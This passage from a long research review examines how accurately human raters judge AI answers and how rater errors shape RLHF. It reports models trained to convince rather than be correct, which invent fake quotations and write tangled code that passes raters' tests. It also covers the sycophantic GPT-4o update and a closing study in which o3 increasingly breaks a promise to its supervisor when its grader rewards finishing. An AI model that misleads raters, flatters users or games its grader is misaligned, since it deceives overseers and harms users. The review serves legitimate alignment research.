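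Confident wording may matter less to persuasion than the quiz study suggests. In that study, words such as "definitely" and "completely" partly explained why Claude was more persuasive than people. In the 2026 experiments, the AI used such words less often than people did, and controlling for them didn't reduce its advantage. Training raters to distrust a confident tone would therefore probably not protect them from a calmly worded answer that makes 37 claims.

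### Does knowing the subject help?

Knowing the answer to a question must help people resist arguments for a wrong one, because someone who is sure that Darwin sailed on the Beagle won't easily be talked out of it. It is less clear whether general knowledge of a subject protects people from such arguments when they don't know the specific answer.

The 2026 experiments suggest that knowing more about an issue helps people resist persuasion a little. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people with less knowledge of the issue (the 25th percentile) and 5.4 points among those with more (the 75th percentile). But these figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how much knowledge reduced persuasion overall. Also, a well-informed person who changes their mind about a policy hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

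Liu and colleagues used a quiz of general knowledge and forecasting questions, all with right answers. When human advisers argued for the wrong answer, people chose it on 35% of all questions and on 28% when forecasts are excluded. People are less likely to know the answer to a forecasting question, so this fits the idea that knowledge protects them from persuasion. The evidence is weak, though, because people with no idea about a forecast would often choose the wrong answer without any persuasion.

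Neither study had a model argue with specialists about their own field. Expert raters face such arguments when they read a strong model's wrong answer. Researchers could test this by having chemists with doctorates answer GPQA chemistry questions alone, then showing them a model's argument for a wrong option. Counting how many abandon a correct answer would show how well a doctorate protects against such arguments.

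## What the cases show together: where judgments approach chance

How well raters judge an answer depends partly on how far the subject is beyond what they know. No study covers the full range from recipes to research, so the best available evidence comes from comparing separate studies, even though they measured different things.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked non-experts to judge a model's answers to science questions that most of them couldn't solve. The participants were high school graduates, and the questions were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of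 the wrong ones, and 53.8% of their verdicts were correct.

Another group also read the model's reasoning. They accepted more of the right answers (75.0%) and about as many of the wrong ones (54.0%), so their accuracy was higher, at 60.4%. With only 25 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

### From 44% and 10% to 79%

Several studies had people judge one item at a time, and signal detection theory can turn their results into an expected accuracy for comparisons. Teaching-video raters in the study by Dong and colleagues disagreed with 44% of the planted false scores and 10% of the correct ones. The conversion takes four steps:

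1. z(0.44) = −0.15 and z(0.10) = −1.28
2. d′ = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13
3. d′/√2 = 0.80
4. Φ(0.80) = 0.79

Raters caught 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. With the same 10% false-alarm rate, these convert to accuracies of 82% and 77%.

The table lists the main cases. Its last column gives direct measurements for comparing tasks and conversions for judging tasks.

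| Task | Raters | What the study measured | Chance level | Result | Accuracy in pairwise comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat answers | Crowdworkers against experts | Agreeing | | 76% | |
| Programs, after running them | Two experienced programmers | Agreeing | About 50% | 83% | |
| Medical advice | Lay readers | Judging | 50% | 54% | 64% |
| Near-duplicate skin photographs | Medically screened crowd | Judging | 79% | 96% | |
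| Wrong diagnoses of skin photographs | Medically screened crowd | Judging | 68% | 67% | |
| Medical conversations | Physicians | Agreeing | 65% | 77.5% | |
| Graduate science questions | Non-experts | Answering | 25% | 34% | |
| Graduate science questions | Experts | Answering | 25% | 65% | |
| Engineering entrance exam | High school graduates | Judging | 50% | 54% | 54% |
| Neuroscience results | Neuroscientists | Comparing | 50% | 63% | 63% |
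| AI research ideas | Majority of five researchers | Comparing | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| Short proofs | Undergraduates | Judging | 50% | 57% | |
| Short proofs | Mathematicians | Judging | 50% | 79% | |
| Office work | Professionals | Agreeing | 50–56% | 71% | |
| Scores for teaching videos | Graduates with teaching experience | Judging | 50% | 44% caught, 10% false alarms | 79% |
| Quiz, with Claude arguing for the wrong answer | Lay quiz takers | Answering | 50% | 55% | |
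| Tests of web pages | Practitioners | Comparing | 50% | 48.5% | 48.5% |

The chance column's two figures for skin photographs are the scores a worker would get by never flagging anything. The entry for chat is blank because its chance level depends on how often raters call ties.

The last column is empty where a conversion would need an assumption that is probably false. Agreement gives at best an upper limit on accuracy. The proof studies had only one valid argument, too few to estimate how often people accept valid proofs. The estimates of 56% for non-experts and 77% for experts on the graduate science questions assume that a model's arguments make no difference.

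The table does not isolate the effect of expertise. The neuroscientists had ten years' experience on average, while Dong and colleagues counted anyone with a degree and some teaching experience as an expert. Experts also supplied many of the reference labels, which favours raters who share their training. Any of these differences could produce a ten-point gap between two rows.

### A curve that stops at one half

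Test theory, the statistics of designing and scoring exams, offers a simple curve for how accuracy should fall as tasks get harder:

P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.5 · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the rater's skill, b is the difficulty of the task on the same scale, and a is the steepness, or how sharply accuracy changes when skill and difficulty are close. A rater whose skill equals the difficulty is right 75% of the time. The next table assumes a steepness of 1, an expert skill of 2 and a novice skill of 0.

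| Difficulty b | Expert | Novice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 99% | 94% |
| 1 | 87% | 63% |
| 4 | 56% | 51% |

Expertise adds more than 20 points on the middle task and about five on the other two. If real raters follow a curve like this, a study that finds no difference between experts and non-experts may have used tasks that were too easy or too hard.

The curve never falls below one half because σ is never negative. In the formula, a rater with no useful knowledge is right half the time, and knowledge can only raise that accuracy. That is reasonable for an exam with neutral options, but the formula can't describe undergraduates who accept a faulty proof because its algebra is easy to follow.

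The model that Gröger and colleagues used to pool votes on skin photographs allows a worker's accuracy to fall below chance. A worker with negative ability is more likely to be wrong than right on every photograph. By contrast, a rater who is misled by confident prose will be wrong only when the prose favours the wrong answer, and may do well the rest of the time.

### Substance and style

A second model gives the rater two cues. One is the difference in substance between the correct answer and the wrong one, as far as the rater can detect it. The other is the difference in style:

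P(correct answer chosen) = σ(w_c · Δsubstance + w_s · Δstyle)

The weights w_c and w_s determine how strongly each cue affects the choice. Suppose the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is polished, so that Δsubstance is 1 and Δstyle is −1, and everyone has w_s = 0.5. An expert with w_c = 2 has a total of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and chooses correctly 82% of the time. A novice with w_c = 0.3 has a total of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and chooses correctly 45% of the time.

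When the correct answer is the better written of the two, the expert picks it 92% of the time and the novice 69%. In a test where the correct answer is better written in half the questions and the wrong answer in the other half, the novice would score 57%. A researcher who saw only that average would conclude that the novice had a little skill and miss that the novice picks the wrong answer more often than not when it is better written.

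Harder tasks lower w_c, because the rater notices less of what makes one answer correct. They don't necessarily lower w_s, because a rater can see that an answer is well organised without knowing the subject. An expert working far outside their field could therefore end up with the same weights as a novice and the same 45% accuracy.

### How much style weighs

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave early evidence for the style cue in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). They instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed more errors in the authoritative answers. They reported more errors than usual in the cautious answers, although the researchers found fewer there. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels may be biased, and the models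 are now old.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, estimated the weight of style from 127,092 French-language votes on Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. Their equation has the same form as the two-cue model, with a general rating for each chatbot in place of substance. With length, vocabulary and other features held constant, an answer one standard deviation ahead in its use of bold text had 11.0% better odds of winning. The gain was 16.8% for a more varied vocabulary and 8.3% for greater length.

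These effects are smaller than the 0.5 in the example. An 11.0% increase in the odds is a weight of ln(1.11) = 0.10, which turns an even choice into 52.6% against 47.4%. If the wrong answer leads by one standard deviation in each of bold text, vocabulary and length, the weights add up to about 0.34, and the novice in the example would choose correctly 49% of the time. Ordinary formatting therefore seems more likely to lower a weak rater's accuracy to chance than to far below it, and a deliberate argument for a wrong answer probably has a larger effect than bold text.

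Some of what these estimates count as style may be real quality, since a longer answer can be more complete and bold text can make it easier to use. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but the adjusted ranking did not clearly match outside measures of capability any better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

Evidence is mixed on whether experts give style less weight. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to questions about the scientific literature. The weight for length was 0.141, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 on arenas open to the general public. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes with more controls and found no significant effect of length. However, it found a large effect in a second dataset, where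 raters with doctoral training compared 169 pairs of answers.

Researchers and general users differ more clearly in how they respond to citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), general users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with weights of 0.27 and 0.29. Among SciArena's researchers, an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, after Hou and colleagues controlled for the variety of sources. The two analyses used different controls, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that researchers look at what a citation supports while general users take its presence as a good sign.

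### What happens within one study

The best evidence on difficulty comes from studies that gave the same people easier and harder versions of one task, because recruitment, pay and instructions then stay the same. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, also compared experts with crowdworkers at both levels of difficulty. Raters decided whether a political text dealt with a given topic, such as fiscal policy or climate security. For two published studies, the researchers chose the ten texts on which 13 language models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Five specialists with doctorates labelled the texts, as did crowdworkers and the three researchers, who are doctoral students in political science.

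| Pair of raters | Agreement on easy texts | Agreement on hard texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two experts | 93% | 60% |
| Two doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Two crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |
| An expert and a crowdworker | 68% | 66% |

The experts' advantage over the crowd was 33 points on the easy texts and disappeared on the hard ones. If errors were independent, the experts' accuracy would have fallen from about 97% on easy texts to 72% on hard ones, while the crowd's would have risen from 73% to 78%. Under the same assumption, an expert and a crowdworker would agree on 71% of the easy texts and 63% of the hard ones, which is close to the actual figures. This match doesn't rule out shared mistakes, so the accuracies are still rough estimates.

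The exam-theory curve describes the experts fairly well, but it predicts that crowdworkers will improve on easy texts, and they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues expected crowdworkers to pay less attention. Someone who skims every text has a nearly flat curve, so easier texts won't improve their accuracy much. Developers who see low agreement among crowdworkers might conclude that the task is too hard when the raters aren't reading the texts.

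Texts were classed as "hard" when language models disagreed about them, usually, it seems, because of ambiguity. On another task in the same project, clearer instructions raised Krippendorff's alpha among the three doctoral students from about 0.27 to 0.64, so the experts may have disagreed because the rules were vague rather than because they lacked knowledge. With 20 texts at each level, the percentages are imprecise, but a fall of 33 points is too large to be explained by luck.

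Palod and colleagues' study comes closer to varying knowledge itself. Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Participants who saw only the answer were 80.0% accurate when they said they knew the solution, 47.4% when they thought they might find it, and 46.7% when they said they couldn't.

Accuracy appears to drop sharply, and people who could "maybe" solve a problem did no better than those who had no idea. But the overall accuracy of 53.8% implies that the first group contains only about 40 judgments, so its 80.0% accuracy has a margin of error of around 12 points. Participants also placed themselves in these groups, so those who claimed to know more solutions may have been more able or more careful in general.

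Accuracy fell more gradually in the teaching-video study, where Dong and colleagues varied the size of the planted errors. With false alarms held at 10%, the shares of errors caught convert to pairwise accuracies of 84% for four-point errors, 77% for three-point errors and 70% for two-point errors. No one needed outside knowledge to spot these errors, so the decline reflects how visible they were. It is therefore unsafe to attribute every drop in accuracy to missing expertise.

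Checking diagnoses of the skin photographs was harder than spotting near duplicates and also took more expertise, so comparing the two tasks can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of expertise. Gröger and colleagues' pooling model estimated that only 8.4% of the crowd's verdicts on diagnoses were wrong, but a majority of the dermatologists disagreed with a third of the verdicts they checked. The cases they checked may have been more doubtful than average, or the crowd may have shared misconceptions that the model couldn't detect.

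### Where the evidence puts each group

Non-experts judge answers at close to chance when they couldn't have answered the question themselves and can't test the answer. An entrance exam for engineering students is hard enough to cause this, so for most adults the problem starts well below doctoral level. The results for graduate science questions and for undergraduates reading short proofs fit this pattern. Lay readers of medical advice probably fit it too, although their converted score of 64% may reflect some real skill and the physicians' labels were disputable.

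Experts have their largest measured advantage on two of these tasks, the graduate science questions and the short proofs.

Even experts approach chance when they predict outcomes nobody has observed yet, such as which research idea will work, which web page will sell more or which political message will persuade. Neuroscientists predicting experimental results did somewhat better, with 63% accuracy. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) may add another case. Experts rated AI-written plans for cancer research, and the reliability coefficient for overall quality was negative, meaning two experts' ratings of the same plan were no more alike than ratings of different plans. But the study was exploratory, and the plans may have been about equally good.

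*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) summarises the psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 explanation that expert judgment is strongest when a problem breaks into parts, has verifiable standards and gives regular feedback. Proofs fit this description well and research ideas don't, but web-page testing is an exception to the pattern despite its quick feedback.

Neither group is near chance when people can see the relevant facts, as with duplicate photographs or an error that anyone can check against a video. But people still have to check those facts. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 24 professionals $70 an hour to judge AI answers to reasoning questions that required no specialist knowledge. The researchers planted errors in some answers by changing the conclusion of a sound step-by-step analysis. The participants rejected only 25% of these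 answers when they were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long.

The raters correctly judged 71–81% of the sound answers. For short answers, they accepted faulty conclusions about as often as correct ones. Only seven answers across the three lengths were faulty, so one unusual question could account for much of the difference between lengths. But low accuracy at every length shows that accuracy can approach chance for reasons other than a lack of expertise.

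Chat and office work can't be placed on this scale because the studies show only how often people agree about them, and disagreement may reflect taste rather than error.

### Could the studies make raters look worse than they are?

Many of these studies used unusually hard items, so near-chance judgments may be less common in practice than in the studies. If raters are right on 80% of ordinary comparisons and on 52% of the hardest tenth, they are right on 77% overall. The low accuracy on the hardest tenth is real, but a study limited to those items doesn't show how well raters do on the rest. The overall figure, in turn, doesn't show that raters are close to chance on the hardest items.

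The 34% in the table appears to cover all the graduate science questions, not just the Diamond subset. Using only that subset would be a more serious problem, because its questions were chosen because people got them wrong. Palod and colleagues drew half of each participant's problems at random from a benchmark, and made half the answers wrong by design. A strong model makes far fewer mistakes, so its raters will see fewer wrong answers, but those may be harder to recognise.

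Small samples leave more doubt about the exact figures. Distinguishing 54% accuracy from 50% takes about 600 judgments, and Palod and colleagues' answer-only group made at most 200. The expert majorities were right on 22 of 45 pairs of research ideas and 24 of 50 pairs of web pages, or 46 of 95 in total. The margin of error on that total is ten points, so a true accuracy above about 60% is unlikely on such items. It is fair to call these results "near chance", but "at chance" would claim too much because they don't establish that the experts were guessing.

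Short time limits don't fully explain why judgments approach chance. GPQA's non-experts spent over half an hour on each question and could search the web, while Palod and colleagues expected their participants to finish eight problems in about 20 minutes. On a two-option scale, the groups scored 56% and 54% respectively. GPQA's graduate-level questions are harder, so the extra time may have helped, but the non-experts still scored close to chance. Extra time probably helps most when raters would recognise the fault once they reached it, as with the programmers whose reviews ended too soon.

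The result from everyday chat fits the two-cue model worst. Jha found that crowds and experts disagreed about as often when two models were far apart in quality as when they were closely matched, with a correlation of 0.03 between the quality gap and disagreement. Under the two-cue model, they should disagree less often when the gap is large, because a large difference in substance should push both groups towards the better answer.

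Part of the explanation may be that Jha compared the quality of models, not of individual answers. The sorting also wasn't based on how much knowledge a prompt demanded, so it doesn't test whether non-experts fall behind on specialist questions. But it means a developer can't find the comparisons that need an expert by looking for models close together on a leaderboard.

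## What happens to a model trained on weak comparisons

Developers can't easily tell which comparisons need an expert, so the training data includes votes from raters who can't judge the answers. How much these votes harm the model depends mostly on whether those raters make random errors or the same ones.

### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose careful raters would choose answer A over answer B with probability p, but random slips reverse a share ε of the votes. A's share of the votes is then

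(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If p is 90% and slips reverse 30% of the votes, A gets 66% of them. The fitted difference in reward falls from 2.20 to 0.66, but the reward model still ranks A above B. It keeps that ranking for any ε below one half. At one half, the votes on every pair split evenly, and above it the ranking reverses.

A developer can compensate by asking several raters about each pair and keeping the majority verdict. If raters err independently and each is right with probability p, a 95% chance of a correct majority takes about

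n = 2.7 × p(1 − p)/(p − ½)²

votes. That is 65 votes if raters are right 60% of the time, and about 270 if they are right 55% of the time. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Accuracy of each rater | 9 votes | 65 votes | 269 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 73% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 62% | 79% | 95% |
| 45% | 38% | 21% | 5% |

In the last row, every extra vote makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Even the first row overstates the majority's accuracy, because real raters share some of their errors. If the correlation between their votes is only 0.1, no number of raters gives more information than ten independent ones, and a large group whose members are each right 60% of the time would reach the right verdict only about three-quarters of the time.

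Few developers collect 65 votes on one pair, but a reward model also averages votes across similar pairs, so the same arithmetic applies to each kind of question.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler tested this by deliberately adding errors to training data in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They trained a small model with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model. A much larger reward model supplied the correct labels, so they could set the error rate exactly. They then counted how often this reward model preferred the trained model's answers to the ones it gave before training.

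At error rates below 30%, ten more points of error lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time at a 45% error rate, and won less than half the time only when the labels were completely random. This pattern makes sense if training needs only the right ranking, which the labels preserve until the signal is too small to distinguish from chance.

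Moderate random error also did little damage in other experiments. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting 25% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.3% to 80.4%. Fully random labels lowered it to 53.2%. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), reversing 40% of the labels lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 57.0%.

Accuracy can hide a loss of signal, however, because it measures only whether the reward model ranks the better answer first, not by how much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on votes about chatbot answers, with up to half of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the average reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers halved with about 16% of the labels reversed in the smaller model's training data, and about 33% in the larger one's.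 By the formula above, the gap should halve at 19% for pairs on which careful raters would split 90–10.

Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were reversed, the picks were no better than random ones. The damaged model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

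The original labels were also imperfect. Wu had 50 people judge pairs from the same dataset, and their judgments matched its labels only 56.1% of the time. If many of the original labels were already wrong, the experiment's true error rates were higher than stated.

The harm also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners, most of the signal survived, but reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. Gao and colleagues had found that three kinds of error did about equal harm at the same error rate, even though one kind fell mostly on close pairs. The results probably differ because Gao's simulated raters were right more than half the time on even the closest pairs, while Wu's labels were wrong on all of them. Raters who average 70% accuracy could therefore train a fairly good reward model or a nearly useless one.

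As Wu reversed more labels, the smaller reward model also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were wrong. Random labels contain no preference for long answers, so this preference must have come from the model or the training method.

A plausible written reason for a vote is weak evidence that the rater compared the answers carefully. In another of Wu's experiments, participants asked to justify their choice were sometimes shown the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed in only 9% of 200 cases. One participant, who had chosen a different explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. This doesn't mean the original votes were wrong.

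### Teachers of unequal expertise

Standard training gives every rater's vote the same weight. If raters are independent and each rater's accuracy p is known, the best weight for a vote is the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right, ln(p/(1 − p)). An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and a non-expert who is right 55% of the time gets 0.20, so the expert's vote counts about eleven times as much. If one such expert picks A and three such non-experts pick B, a simple majority would choose B, but A is the better answer 83% of the time.

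In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) measured how much worse a model performs when its training ignores differences in rater expertise. They used two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. Four simulated teachers compared pairs of attempts, and each was reliable only on some kinds of attempt. The walker's average final score was 259 when a randomly chosen teacher judged each pair. It was 890 when the teacher with the most expertise on each pair judged it.

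The same change raised the cart's score from 396 to 756, but scores varied so much across the five runs that the improvement could be luck. The walking result is clearer, and it is surprising because the simulated teachers were never less accurate than a coin flip. Random error can apparently do a lot of harm when votes are limited and nobody knows which are reliable.

The program in this experiment had information that developers normally lack about which teacher was the most expert. Asking raters to assess their own expertise may not help much. Neuroscientists who rated their expertise highly were only slightly more accurate at predicting results, and the difference could be due to chance. Some pairs in the simulation also fell outside every teacher's area. A developer whose raters were tax lawyers and physicians would face the same problem with a question about the tax treatment of a clinical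 trial.

### How optimisation enlarges a shared error

When 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer, its lead in reward is only 0.41, but the last step of RLHF can turn this modest preference into a strong habit. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of weight β, for moving away from the starting model. If it succeeded completely, the new probability of each answer would be

π_new ∝ π_start × e^(r/β)

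so a lead of Δr in reward multiplies an answer's odds by e^(Δr/β). Suppose the starting model gives the confident wrong answer 20% of the time.

| Weight of the penalty, β | Odds multiplied by | Confident wrong answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 94% |

If 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer, a model trained with a weak penalty will give that answer almost every time. The same amplification helps when errors are random: if noise has cut the correct answer's share of the votes from 90% to 66%, a weaker penalty can still make the model strongly favour it. But weakening the penalty to make up for noisy votes also amplifies any error that raters share.

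Real training only approximates this formula. The actual change also depends on the model's capacity and the training procedure (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026).

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula to analyse sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that training increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than the correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model agrees, and if it almost never does, there is almost nothing to amplify.

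Because the exponential gives great weight to very high rewards, a few answers can decide the outcome. Suppose a model agrees half the time and every correction has a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% have a reward of 0, and the other 5% are unusually charming and have a reward of 3. Corrections have a much higher average reward, and training with β at 1 lowers the rate of agreement from 50% to 42%. With β at 0.5, the charming answers dominate and the rate rises to 74%. A developer who tested only the milder setting, with β at 1, would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

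Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement. This bias comes partly from raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that matching the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of which answer people prefer. It also cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies raters' slight preference for longer answers. Reward models can also add their own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations in tests that isolated superficial features of answers.

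Higher satisfaction can come with less reliable answers. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, about a marketplace, it also substantially increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### Raters before and after RLHF

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to detect, which none of those results shows. They used two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice between two options. The other wrote programs for competition problems.

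The reading model was trained separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's evaluations of answers and arguments for the same kind of task, and the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for code, so programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest of the benchmark's tests. This reward imitated the raters' own simple tests, and its results correlated with the raters' verdicts almost as well as two raters' verdicts did with each other.

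Thirty-five native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the reading answers, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had already dismissed 10 other people from each group for careless work, cheating or low accuracy. The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for each reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program. Correct verdicts earned more. For programs, pay ranged from $1 for a confident mistake to $9 for a confident correct verdict.

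| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after RLHF in all three cases, but the models' answers were barely more often correct. Raters' accuracy fell by 7 to 16 points. Between 71% and 90% of raters judged the trained model's answers less accurately, so the rise in errors wasn't due to a few gullible people. Raters also tried at least as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

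An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two options is worse than guessing, and with 250 answers, luck can't easily explain the gap. If about half of the model's answers were right, raters would have accepted about 65% of its wrong answers but only about 48% of its right ones. This is a rough estimate, because the false acceptance rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Still, raters seem to have found the wrong answers more convincing than the right ones.

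Wen and colleagues read the answers and found that the reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions became more convincing. Before training, they were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. When the trained model argued that open access would increase publishers' funds, it produced what looked like quotations from the passage, full of economic statistics. A rater who accepted the answer cited both the statement and the statistics. The trained model also contradicted itself less, and its faulty reasoning was harder to spot.

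After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops. Raters gave up trying to follow the logic and relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. For one problem, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's only 26.8%. The error in the earlier program was easy to find because the code was clearly organised, but the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote.

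To check whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness, using the official answers and the full set of tests. The models then gave more correct answers, and false acceptances rose much less. The models therefore learned to be convincing because the reward couldn't distinguish convincing answers from correct ones, not because of RLHF itself.

### Did the model have a fair chance to be right?

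Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this study and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reported serious problems in the reading task. They found that the training program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, although the passages average about 5,000, and estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. When they repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

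They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full passages, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, where Wen and colleagues had found almost no improvement. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall.

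The original researchers defend their design in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that common training software also cuts long inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates a rater who has no time to check a long source. The second argument has some merit, since a rater who can't follow a proof or judge a diagnosis is much like a reward model that isn't given the passage. But it doesn't explain why the language model wasn't given the passage either, when a developer would normally provide the text a model has to answer questions about.

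Given the critique, the reading results are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading when they can reach the correct answer, because the model in the re-run became more accurate. The results are still relevant to questions that neither the model nor the reward model can answer. On those questions, according to the two-cue model from the previous section, training can improve only the style.

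Chandna and colleagues used no human raters in the re-run, so they didn't test whether the new model's remaining wrong answers were more convincing. They didn't repeat the version with the 58.5% error rate, although its reward model also lacked the passage. For programs, they found that the software had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't retrain the programming model, but they would be surprised if these faults explained most of its effect.

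Nobody seems to have repeated the human part of the study with a newer model. The raters were also hurried, and nobody compared them with more expert raters. A current model would get far more of these questions right, so raters would have fewer errors to catch, but we can't infer from the 2024 figures how often they would catch them.

### When users and expert testers disagreed

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for the approval of a product's users has produced misleading behaviour. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

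The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Several things changed at once, including the use of memory and newer data, so it's unclear from this case how much of the harm came from the ratings alone.

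Before release, the new model did well in automated evaluations, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who knew its written rules for model behaviour well, said the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

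A larger trial would probably have measured more precisely how much users like agreement, without showing that this preference is a bad guide. The experts' doubts were vague and came from far fewer people, but they were the only correct warning in the account. One episode can't show that experts are generally better at detecting such problems, especially since OpenAI identified these doubts as important only after the release had gone wrong.

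### Models that side with the grader

The sycophantic model had learned one habit that users rewarded. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. A grader is whatever scores the model's answers, such as a reward model or a set of tests. The strategy is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

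*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models had learned about the grader. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the documents for one copy, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. In those for another copy, the preferences were reversed.

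Comparing the two copies' code shows whose preference carries more weight. Across 14 coding tests and three style features, the grader's influence grew during the training run relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so later versions were not just more responsive to documents in general.

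Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment using honesty instead. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then turns out to need the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Promise broken: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
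| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

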